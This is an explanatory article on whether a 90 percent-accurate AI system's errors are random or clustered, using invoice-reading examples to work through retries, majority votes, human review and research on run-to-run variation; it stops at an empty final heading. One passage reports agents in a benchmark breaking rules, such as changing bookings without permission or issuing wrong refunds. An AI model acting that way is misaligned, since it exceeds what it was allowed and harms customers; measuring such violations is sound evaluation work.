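# Can a 90 percent-accurate AI system be relied on? How its errors cluster and how to find out

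## What a 90 percent accuracy figure does and does not say

Accuracy is the most common measure of how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system performs. It is the share of correct outputs over a stated set of cases, where a case is one input, such as an invoice or a question. Developers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Many current systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce their answers piece by piece. A company that wants to use such a system for bill payments or customer service often has little besides the accuracy figure to judge it by.

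At 90 percent accuracy, the company can expect about 100 errors in 1,000 cases, but it does not know which 100. Every case may be equally likely to go wrong, or the system may fail almost always on a few kinds of case and almost never on the rest. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make this point about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as databases and web browsers. They write that the accuracy figure alone does not show whether an agent's failures are random or fall predictably on certain tasks. The two patterns need different safeguards. A firm can send a kind of invoice that the system often gets wrong to a clerk, but it needs some check on all invoices if the errors may fall on any of them.

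### An average over cases and over runs

A run is one attempt by the system at a case, and the same case can go through the system many times. The chance that the system gets one particular case right on a fresh run is the per-case success probability, p. For a set of N cases, accuracy is the mean of these probabilities:

accuracy = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Very different sets of values can have the same mean. Suppose a company receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month and can choose among three systems to read the amount due from each. System A has p = 0.9 on every invoice. System B always reads 900 of the invoices correctly and always misreads the other 100, which are handwritten. System C has p = 0.99 on 800 clean printouts and p = 0.54 on 200 poor scans.

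| System | Average | Expected errors in 1,000 invoices | Accuracy if the difficult share doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on all invoices | 100, on any invoice | 90% (no difficult share) |
| B | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 | 100, all on handwritten invoices | 80% |
| C | 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.9 | 8 on clean printouts, 92 on poor scans | 81% |

The last column follows from accuracy being an average over a particular mix of cases. If the company takes on a group of small tradesmen who write their bills by hand, System B's accuracy can fall from 90 to 80 percent even if the software doesn't change. Conversely, a test set with few handwritten invoices will overstate System B's accuracy.

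*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without saying which they mean. Even generalized accuracy is a guide to future cases only if they resemble the tested ones, and the tradesmen's invoices would not.

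The difference between the three systems also has an exact expression. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of test results into two parts:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance comes from differences in p between cases, and prediction variance comes from different answers to the same case. When each outcome is either right or wrong, the total variance depends only on the accuracy, so it is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for Systems A, B and C. All of it is prediction variance in System A and all of it is data variance in System B, while System C has 0.0324 of data variance and 0.0576 of prediction variance. The data variance's share of the total, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, is therefore 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.36 for C. A test with one run per case estimates only the total, so its list of right and wrong marks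 would look the same for all three systems unless somebody checked what the misread invoices had in common.

Real test results show the same contrast in a milder form. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the NIST publication, compares two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, one on solving word problems about small tables of data and the other on judging whether logical arguments are valid. A group of language models averaged roughly 83 percent on both. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each single question, but their performance varied more from one question to the next. The logic problems showed the opposite pattern. The table problems are therefore closer to System B and the logic problems to System A, although the result describes the group of models and not any one of them.

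### Two meanings of "random"

People who call AI errors random may mean that the output varies, as when a system reads the same invoice twice and returns two different amounts. They may also mean that an observer cannot predict the errors. These properties often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

Variation from run to run has well-understood causes. A language model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities. In most settings, the software then draws one token using a pseudo-random number generator, adds it to the text and repeats. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe how one different token can lead an agent to a different search or database query, and so to a different outcome. They also stress that the draw is reproducible in principle, since the same model, input,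 numerical environment and generator state produce the same output. Users of a commercial service rarely control all of these, and the documents the system retrieves may change between runs even when the user's request does not.

AI agents can give inconsistent results even when random sampling is turned off. Rabanser and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls how freely a model departs from the most likely token, to zero wherever a model offered the setting, and agents still succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. Some of the remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of operations can change the final digits, and servers process requests in batches whose size may alter that order. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a passage in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, named changing server load, which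 changes batch size, as the primary reason nearly all hosted models give varying outputs. A user's answer may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

These small numerical differences matter more when the model's probabilities are closer to even. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured their effect on token probabilities across several models and types of processor, and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A token with nearly all of the probability will therefore come out almost every time, whether or not it is the right one, so stable output is not evidence that the output is correct.

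An error can therefore repeat on every run and still surprise the user. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated many versions of simple school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In one, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and 2/7 of the golf balls are blue. There are 24 blue golf balls, but the small model gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, answered 12. About 82 percent of its failures on this type of problem involved the fraction 2/7, and it rarely failed with other values. A user who had seen it handle only other fractions would have had no reason to expect errors with 2/7.

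Whether an error is foreseeable depends on what the observer knows. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) sorted test questions by subject or by school standard and found sizable groups on which models had high error rates. Automated methods only partly recovered these known patterns, but people who had learned the patterns became better at anticipating when a model would fail. The models included GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, which are now old, but any model can have a pattern of errors for years without its users knowing.

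Engineers who sort errors by hand use "systematic" in a related way. *Do It Right!* (2026), a methodology for building language-processing systems, calls errors systematic only when they share a cause, such as a term missing from the system's dictionary, and random when they have no single root cause, as with novel misspellings. A system may well fail on the same novel misspelling every time. The error still counts as random because nobody could have listed the misspelling beforehand and no single repair would remove the error along with many others.

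Unpredictable errors can be worse for a firm than frequent ones. Rabanser and colleagues consider an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. They judge that it may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable where its output is the final action.

### Four places where errors can cluster

Errors cluster when they fall together more often than independent chance would produce. This can happen in four places:

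- Repeated runs of one case. If the software misreads an invoice today, it will probably misread the same invoice tomorrow. System B is the extreme example.
- Kinds of case. Handwritten invoices fail far more often than printed ones. A group that a person can describe and measure separately in this way is a slice.
- Steps of one task. An agent that picks the wrong supplier at the start may go on to fetch the wrong contract and approve the wrong price.
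- Different models. Two products from two companies may both misread the same invoice, so that the second is a poor check on the first.

Errors can cluster in one of these places without clustering in another. The 100 invoices that System B misreads might not be handwritten or share any other feature a clerk would recognise. System B would then misread the same invoices on every run, but the firm would have no rule for avoiding the errors. Where errors cluster also matters for the remedy, since clustering changes what a vote among several runs can achieve and how often a long chain of steps is completed.

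### Scattered mistakes or a few repeated ones

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, a January 2025 article by Schneier and Sanders in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, makes the best-known case that AI errors are scattered. It starts with the safeguards people use against their own mistakes, such as casinos rotating dealers and surgical teams counting instruments. These safeguards work because human errors follow familiar patterns. People err at the edges of their knowledge, someone who makes one calculus mistake tends to make others, and tired people make more mistakes. People also often admit when something is beyond their knowledge.

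Language models, on this account, show none of these signs. Their errors seem to come at random times and do not cluster around particular topics. A model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it would sound equally confident in both cases. Schneier and Sanders conclude that AI needs safeguards of its own. They suggest, among other things, asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which a person would find intolerable. This helps to the extent that errors change with the wording or the run, but much less if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

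The essay illustrates its claim that errors are spread evenly but gives no error rates to support it. Some of its other examples point the opposite way, because they describe patterns that a user could learn. Schneier and Sanders mention models that guess familiar place names when asked about an exotic location, and models that lose track of facts in the middle of long documents.

Several research groups hold that models fail in a few repeated ways. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) make this claim about a given model in a given domain, such as writing code in one programming language. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) reports recurring failure patterns across 83 models and 35 datasets. The juggling problem also supports this view, but Kim, Gu and their co-workers counted a failure only when the majority answer from repeated runs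 was wrong. That rule filters out one-off slips, so the 82 percent figure describes persistent errors better than errors in general.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Schneier and Sanders deny that errors cluster by topic, and "problems containing 2/7" is not a topic in the ordinary sense. A model could be equally accurate in chemistry, law and cookery and still fail in all of them whenever a certain multiplication came up. Variation between runs doesn't settle whether errors cluster either. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates error into bias, the tendency to settle on one particular wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to give inconsistent answers. It reports that the variance part of the error grew as models reasoned for longer. This is evidence for run-to-run randomness on long tasks, but a model can be inconsistent on one kind of question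 and consistent on all the others, as System C is.

Running every case a second time would show how many errors repeat. Of the 100 invoices misread on the first run, System A would on average misread 10 again, System C about 42 and System B all 100. A low number would be consistent with mistakes that happen at random times.

To test whether errors cluster by kind of invoice, the firm could sort its 1,000 invoices by kind into ten equal groups before looking at the results. If the errors were spread evenly, each group of 100 would contain about ten, and usually between 4 and 16. If one or two groups held most of the errors, and did so again with next month's invoices, that would be strong evidence of a few repeated failures. Checking the new invoices is essential because anyone who tries enough groupings will find one where errors cluster by chance.

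Errors cluster within a task if a step goes wrong more often after an earlier mistake than after a correct step. If two models were each 90 percent accurate and their errors were independent, both would misread the same invoice about 10 times in 1,000. A count well above that would mean that the models share weaknesses. If models are as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, their stated confidence should be no lower, on average, on the invoices they misread than on the ones they read correctly.

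## Theory: what clustered errors do to chains, retries, votes and review

A firm that finds 90 percent accuracy too low can run the system again when an answer fails a check, take a majority vote among several runs, or pass some cases to a person. Many tasks also take several steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. The effects of retries, votes, human review and multiple steps all depend on how the per-case success probability, p, varies between cases. The table gives the share of correct results for the three systems.

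| Arrangement | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Ten steps on one case, with no failure | 34.9% | 90% | 72.4% |
| Up to two attempts, with a perfect checker | 99.0% | 90% | 95.8% |
| Majority of three runs | 97.2% | 90% | 91.2% |
| A person handles 20% of cases, the hardest ones where anyone can recognise them | 92% | 100% | 99.2% |

These calculations treat repeated runs of the same case as independent, so a failure on one run does not change the chance of failure on the next. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) models AI agents the same way. Over a month of invoices, failures still cluster on the same invoices, because a difficult invoice is difficult on every run.

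### Chains of steps

Suppose that paying an invoice takes ten steps and that the system gets each step right 90 percent of the time. If the steps fail independently, their success probabilities multiply, and the whole payment succeeds with probability 0.9^10 = 0.349. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) states that this rule assumes the task succeeds only if every step does, and that steps fail independently given how much text the agent has to read and how much computation it may use.

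Unless the ten steps fail independently, their 90 percent success rates are little help in predicting how often the payment succeeds. *Odds Law* (Aksu 2026), a theoretical preprint on combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives the limits. A chain cannot succeed more often than its weakest step, and its failure rate cannot exceed the sum of its steps' failure rates. A chain of ten steps at 90 percent can therefore succeed anywhere from 0 to 90 percent of the time. The rate is 0 if every payment has exactly one failed step, and 90 percent if all the failed steps occur in the same tenth of the payments.

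System B reaches the upper limit if all ten steps share the p of the invoice. Every step then fails on a handwritten invoice and no step fails on a printed one. In general, a case with success probability p gets through k steps with probability p^k, and the success rate of the process is the mean of p^k over all cases. For System C this is

0.8 × 0.99^10 + 0.2 × 0.54^10 = 0.7235 + 0.0004 = 0.724

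so nearly all the payments that succeed come from clean printouts.

The same mean describes a customer who asks for the same task k times and needs it done properly every time. Researchers call it pass^k, the probability that k runs of one case all succeed, averaged over cases. It is never lower than the k-th power of the accuracy. For k = 2 the reason is simple, because the mean of p² equals the square of the mean plus the variance of p. System A has no such variance and stays at 0.81, System C gains 0.0324 and reaches 0.8424, and System B gains 0.09 and reaches 0.9. For larger k, the argument uses the shape of the curve p^k. The curve bends upwards, so it never falls below the straight line that touches it at the mean, m:

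p^k ≥ m^k + k × m^(k−1) × (p − m)

Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so averaging both sides over the cases removes the last term and leaves the mean of p^k at least as large as m^k. For k of 2 or more, the two are equal only if every case has the same p. System A therefore has the lowest pass^k of all systems with 90 percent accuracy.

Testers can misestimate the chance that all k runs succeed in two ways. Milletarì and Kundu point out that raising the overall accuracy to the k-th power generally gives a different figure from averaging p^k over tasks, and by the inequality that figure is too low when p varies. For a single task, raising the observed success rate to the k-th power gives too high a figure on average, because chance variation in the observed rate has the same effect as real variation in p. An unbiased estimate is the share of groups of k recorded runs that contain no failure.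 If a system succeeded on nine runs out of ten, half of all possible groups of five contain no failure, whereas 0.9^5 gives 59 percent.

Clustering helps a long process only if the errors fall together in the same run. Suppose the firm adds up ten invoices picked at random. The total is right only if the system has read all ten correctly. Each invoice has its own p and a 90 percent chance overall of being read correctly, so all ten are right 34.9 percent of the time with any of the three systems.

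Real agents can also succeed more often than the product of their step success rates, because they sometimes notice and repair a mistake. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) allows for this by modelling a run as a series of moves between states, such as planning or calling a tool, that ends in success or failure. If an agent noticed half of its failed steps and retried each of those once, with the same 90 percent chance of success, it would complete 94.5 percent of steps and 56.8 percent of ten-step tasks.

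They can do worse if steps become harder as the task goes on. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with invented error rates for an agent that checks a ledger and keeps the text of all earlier transactions as it goes. Its error rate starts at about 1 percent and rises to 5 percent by the 22nd transaction and 19 percent by the hundredth. The agent would get through 22 transactions without a mistake only about half the time, compared with 80 percent at a constant 1 percent. The example shows how much a test of single steps can overstate the reliability of a long task.

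### Retries

A retry needs some way of telling that the first answer was wrong. If the firm simply replaced every answer with a fresh one, accuracy would stay at 90 percent for all three systems. With a perfect checker, such as a bank record that shows the true amount due, the firm can stop at the first correct answer. A case then remains unsolved after k attempts only if all of them fail:

share solved = 1 − mean of (1 − p)^k

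Two attempts solve 99 percent of cases with System A and 95.8 percent with System C. System B stays at 90 percent however many times the firm tries, because p is 0 on every invoice it misreads. System C gains less than System A because nearly all the invoices left after the first attempt are poor scans, which are harder to read.

In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) calculates how many extra attempts this requires. In one example, half the tasks have p = 0.9 and the other half p = 0.1. Allowing up to two attempts per task completes 59 percent of them, compared with 75 percent if every task had p = 0.5. The mixed and uniform sets both average 1.5 attempts per task, so each completed task takes about 2.5 attempts in the mixed set and 2 in the uniform one.

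Huang also replayed recorded runs of a programming agent on 500 software repair tasks, with automatic tests as the checker. The agent completed 59.7 percent with one attempt and 70 percent with up to four. If every task had had the same success probability, four attempts would have completed about 97 percent. Each completed task cost about 70 cents with a single attempt, but each additional task completed by the fourth attempt cost about 10 dollars. All these attempts started from scratch. An agent that sees why its last attempt failed may have a different success probability on the next one, which the calculation does not cover.

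Most checkers make mistakes of their own. Aksu expresses their value through the odds of a correct answer, which is the chance that it is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. An accepted answer has

odds after the check = odds before the check × (share of correct answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

provided that the checker's mistakes are independent of the system's once we know whether the answer is right. Take a checker that accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, which multiplies the odds by 4. System A's odds rise from 9 to 36, so 97.3 percent of accepted answers are correct. On System C's poor scans, the figure rises from 54 to only 82 percent. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often multiplies the odds by 1, and retrying with it achieves nothing.

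Where p is 0, retries can do harm if the checker is imperfect. System B never produces the right amount for a handwritten invoice, but each wrong amount has a 20 percent chance of passing the check. If the checker judges each attempt independently, the chance that it accepts a wrong amount within ten attempts is 89 percent, and the firm then makes a wrong payment. With only one attempt, the check would reject the amount 80 percent of the time, and the firm could hand the invoice to a clerk. Allowing only a few attempts is therefore a sensible precaution for any system that may have cases like these.

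### Majority votes

A firm without a checker can run each case several times and take the most common answer. A majority of three is correct if all three runs are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). System A rises to 97.2 percent. System B gives the same answer three times and stays at 90 percent. System C reaches only 91.2 percent because it makes nearly all its errors on poor scans, where voting raises accuracy only from 54 to 56 percent.

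With more votes, the result depends on whether p is above or below one half. This is the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If each vote is right more than half the time and the votes are independent, a large enough majority is almost certainly right. If each is right less than half the time, it is almost certainly wrong. Aksu applies the theorem to voters that share a cause of error, such as a difficult input. As the number of votes grows, and if no case has p of exactly one half, then

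error rate of the majority → share of cases with p below one half

As the number of runs grows, the error rate of the majority vote approaches 0 for System A and 10 percent for System B. It also approaches 0 for System C, because p on the poor scans is 0.54, just above one half, but System C needs about 180 runs per invoice to reach the 97.2 percent accuracy that System A reaches with three. If p on the poor scans were 0.46, adding runs would push the error rate on those scans toward 100 percent.

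The threshold of one half is exact when there are only two possible answers, or when wrong answers always agree. When wrong answers can differ, as with an invoice total, the accuracy of the most common answer approaches the share of cases where the correct answer is the likeliest single one, according to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). A correct reading with p = 0.4 will win a large vote if six different wrong amounts each have a chance of 0.1, but it will lose if one wrong amount has a chance of 0.6, and more votes cannot help then. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the competing lines of reasoning at the point where they diverge, so that a correct minority can win. This again requires a checker, whose value depends on how well it tells good reasoning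 from bad.

Statisticians have a shorthand for the loss that comes from shared errors. Let r be the correlation between any two votes, which for repeated runs of one system is the intraclass correlation. The share of correct votes among n then has the variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

where p is now the overall accuracy. Among N independent votes the variance would be p(1 − p)/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

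N = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, a panel of 1,000 votes is worth about ten independent ones, and no panel of any size can be worth more than 1/r independent votes. That limit is 2.8 votes for System C, where r = 0.36, and one vote for System B. *Multi-agent Scaling* reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for samples from the same model, which would put the limit below two.

The same discount applies to test runs. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each to estimate average accuracy over all such tasks. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a margin of error nearly three times too small. More runs of the same tasks could not correct this, because there would still be only 20 tasks.

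The effective number describes how much the vote share varies and is only a rough guide to how often the majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) converts it into an accuracy with a bell-curve approximation. For 1,001 votes by System C, the approximation gives 98.7 percent, while the exact figure is 99.9 percent. Two systems with the same r can also have different limits on the majority's accuracy. Anchan and Sen give an example in which a common shock decides all the votes together in a share r of cases, and the votes are independent in the rest. The majority's error rate then cannot fall below r times a single vote's error rate. With r = 0.36 and 90 percent accuracy, this floor is 3.6 percent, although System C has the same r and no floor. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), where the shared influence follows a bell curve, any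 positive correlation produces a floor. A firm that relies on voting therefore needs to know how many of its cases have p below one half, which it cannot learn from the accuracy or the correlation.

Different systems may still fail on the same inputs. Engineers faced this problem with conventional software long before language models, when they had separate teams write programs for the same job. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) provided a theory of such shared errors in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Its central idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains, is that some inputs are harder than others for whoever writes the program. If two teams work without any contact, and a program by either has the same chance of failing on a given input, the chance that both fail is the mean of the squared failure probability across inputs. This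 exceeds the square of the mean by the variance, just as with pass^k. For failure probabilities like System C's, both programs would fail on 4.2 percent of inputs, compared with 1 percent if all inputs were equally hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this field, that the assumption of independent failures is untenable. The extent to which different language models share errors has to be measured.

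### Review by a person

Sending cases to a person has the opposite relation to clustering. Suppose that a clerk who is always right can handle 20 percent of the invoices. The system's coverage, the share of cases that it handles itself, is then 80 percent, and overall accuracy is

coverage × accuracy on the cases the system keeps + share of cases reviewed

With System A, the firm has no reason to send the clerk one invoice rather than another. The system keeps 80 percent of the invoices at an accuracy of 0.9, so overall accuracy is 0.72 + 0.2 = 92 percent. With System C, the firm can send the clerk all the poor scans. The system keeps the clean printouts at an accuracy of 0.99, so overall accuracy is 0.792 + 0.2 = 99.2 percent. With System B, the clerk can remove every error by handling only the handwritten tenth of the invoices.

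Clustering thus makes repeated runs less useful and makes routing, or deciding case by case who should do the work, more useful. Two extra runs and a vote raise System A's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, while the clerk raises it by only 2. For System C, the vote adds 1.2 points and the clerk adds 9.2. When reviews and errors have known costs, Aksu recommends Chow's rule, a classical criterion under which the system should keep a case only if p exceeds 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If an error costs ten times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.9. System C's poor scans fall well below that threshold and its clean printouts well above it, while all of System A's invoices are exactly at it.

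The advantage of routing depends on recognising the hard cases. If nobody can say what the invoices that System B misreads have in common, the firm has to choose the clerk's invoices at random and gets 92 percent, as with System A. If the firm spots only half of System C's poor scans and fills the rest of the clerk's time with clean printouts, accuracy falls in between, at 94.7 percent.

The firm can also choose cases for review by running every invoice twice and sending the clerk those on which the two amounts differ. The results below assume that two wrong readings of an invoice always give the same amount.

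| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices sent to the clerk | 18% | 0% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy after review | 99.0% | 90% | 95.8% |

System A now does far better than the 92 percent achieved by blind review, with slightly less work for the clerk. Nobody can predict which invoices it will get wrong, but a second run reveals most of the errors. System B gives the same answer on every run, so the firm can find its errors only through features of the invoices or an outside check. Clustering therefore makes routing by the kind of case more effective and routing by disagreement between runs less effective.

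These results also assume that each case has its own p, which stays the same from run to run. If a temporary fault, such as a bad database connection, spoils several runs in a row, even System A's errors will repeat, and a vote taken within the same minute will help less than the calculation suggests. Errors that repeat for lasting reasons can remove the gain from voting. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where language models cast votes in place of individual citizens, five runs did no better than one.

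Finally, the clerk may find the same cases hard. If clerks read only 80 percent of poor scans correctly, routing all of those scans to them raises System C's accuracy to 95.2 percent instead of 99.2. This is still better than a vote among three runs, but the firm should measure the clerk's accuracy on poor scans specifically.

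## Experiments that run the same case several times

Running the same case several times distinguishes random errors from those caused by a fixed weakness. Researchers have done this with exam questions, software repairs, customer service tasks and simulated votes, usually running each case five or ten times.

### What five runs reveal

Suppose the firm runs all 1,000 invoices five times and counts how often the system reads each one correctly. The table gives the average result in whole invoices.

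| Correct runs out of five | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 590 | 900 | 770 |
| 4 | 328 | 0 | 78 |
| 3 | 73 | 0 | 67 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 4 |

The five runs are unanimous (all right or all wrong) on 59 percent of invoices for System A, 100 percent for System B and 77 percent for System C. A case with success probability p gives five matching outcomes with probability p^5 + (1 − p)^5. For System C, the average over clean printouts and poor scans is

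0.8 × (0.99^5 + 0.01^5) + 0.2 × (0.54^5 + 0.46^5) = 0.761 + 0.013 = 0.774

Unanimity has to be read together with accuracy. A system with p = 0.99 on every invoice would be unanimous on 95 percent of them, even though its errors would not cluster at all. The intraclass correlation allows for this, because it is the variance of p as a share of the total variance. Since the variance of p equals pass^2 minus the square of the accuracy, the calculation for System C runs as follows:

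- pass^2 = 0.8 × 0.99² + 0.2 × 0.54² = 0.8424
- accuracy squared = 0.9² = 0.81
- variance of p = 0.8424 − 0.81 = 0.0324
- total variance = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
- intraclass correlation = 0.0324 / 0.09 = 0.36

In a real test nobody knows p, but the firm can estimate pass^2 by counting the pairs of runs in which both succeed. Five runs of an invoice give ten pairs, and if four of the runs are correct, both runs succeed in six of those ten pairs.

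A system that gets a case wrong five times in a row may still be able to get it right. If its chance of a correct answer, p, is 0.3, it will fail all five times in 17 percent of such experiments. System C never read four of the invoices correctly, but they are ordinary poor scans with p = 0.54. Showing that p is below 0.05, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, would take 59 straight failures. The distinction matters because retries can solve a case with p = 0.3 but not one with p = 0.

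### Changing answers at fixed settings

A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next even at temperature zero, a setting developers once expected to make its output repeat exactly. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. It ran each set ten times with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

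The variation depended heavily on the task. When the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-4o chose the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6 percent of logic puzzles about the order of three objects, but on only half of the college mathematics questions. Its full wording differed between runs on every mathematics question. Answers tended to be less stable when outputs were longer. A small model, Llama-3-8B, gave identical results when Atil and colleagues ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, which suggests that the way companies serve their models causes much of the variation.

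Repeated runs of an agent can diverge more, because each step changes what the agent sees next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran programming agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent repairs faults in real software and automatic tests check the repair. They combined three models with two agent set-ups and two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. A single configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the benchmark. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the agent then tried different repairs.

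Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread, and it could lower accuracy. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for programming, solved 31.4 percent of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero. Another open model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at both settings. A firm therefore cannot rely on a lower temperature to make results more consistent, and should measure how the change affects accuracy.

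### The Princeton reliability study

In the broadest experiment of this kind, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety as well as accuracy, using two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state. GAIA consists of questions that require web searches, files and short programs.

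Every agent attempted each task five times, at zero temperature where the model allowed it. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, injected technical faults and changed the format of the data. The team also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it had finished.

#### Consistency

For each task, let p̂ be the share of the five runs that succeeded. The measure is

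outcome consistency = mean of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks

A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. This scoring formula corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint of the study. Over very many runs, System A would score 0.64, System B 1 and System C 0.77. With only five runs, System A would average 0.71 and System C 0.82, because a few runs of a case often agree by chance.

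A model scores higher on this formula when it repeats a result, whether the result is right or wrong. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a results page for the oldest model in the study, lists an accuracy of 20.5 percent on τ-bench and an outcome consistency of 0.76. The model's failures were concentrated on particular tasks, because a 20.5 percent chance of success on every task would have produced a consistency of about 0.35 over many runs, and still below 0.6 over only three.

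Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure reliability separately from it. A system with p = 0.5 on every case would score 0 and System A scores 0.64, yet the intraclass correlation is 0 for both because neither system's errors cluster in particular cases. A rise in outcome consistency from one model to the next may therefore reflect only higher accuracy.

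Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can attempt a task in more ways. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. The amount of computation they used on the same task also varied, especially on GAIA.

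On GAIA, which sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, consistency tended to rise steadily with difficulty for some models and fall steadily for others. One might have expected it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty, where p is closest to one half. Consistency can be high on the hardest level because an agent that nearly always fails there gets the same result on almost every run.

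#### Robustness

The team divided each model's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy and capped the result at 1. Most models scored close to 1 after technical faults and format changes. However, the fault test was milder than its 20 percent fault rate suggests. The test program disturbed that share of the agent's tool calls, but in the published pseudocode it then itself retried each disturbed call up to three times, with chances of success of 30, 50 and 70 percent. Only about 2 percent of all calls would then end in an error that the agent had to handle.

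Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. The team had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of real users, with typing errors and abbreviations. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped markedly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to run a different search. Five runs with the same wording measure p only for that wording, and a customer who phrases the request differently may have a different chance of success.

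A ratio of two averages can also hide changes in an agent's results on individual tasks. If rewording makes the agent fail five tasks it used to solve and solve five it used to fail, its robustness is still 1.

#### Predictability and safety

Newer models, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. The agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models did worse than older ones. The confidence ratings were still more useful on GAIA, where keeping only the highly rated tasks would have raised accuracy somewhat for most models. On τ-bench, selecting tasks by their ratings would have worked no better than choosing at random for nearly all models.

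To measure safety, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o read the records of the runs and look for rule violations, such as changing a booking without permission. The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare. These results may contain errors because a language model did the judging. The researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score so that a good average could not hide a rare disaster.

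Accuracy rose steadily over two years, but the overall score rose only slightly. The score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

#### How far the results reach

The study used only 26 tasks from τ-bench and 165 from GAIA, with one agent set-up per benchmark. A different set-up could change the results considerably. Running agents at zero temperature may also make them look more consistent than they are at the settings where they work best.

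The small number of τ-bench tasks matters more than the small number of runs. Milletarì and Kundu show how both affect the accuracy measured on M cases with K runs each:

variance of measured accuracy = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / M

For System C and 26 cases, the standard deviation is 5.9 percentage points with one run per case, 4.1 with five, and at least 3.5 however many runs are used. Small differences between models on τ-bench are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

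### Inconsistent agents that repeat their errors

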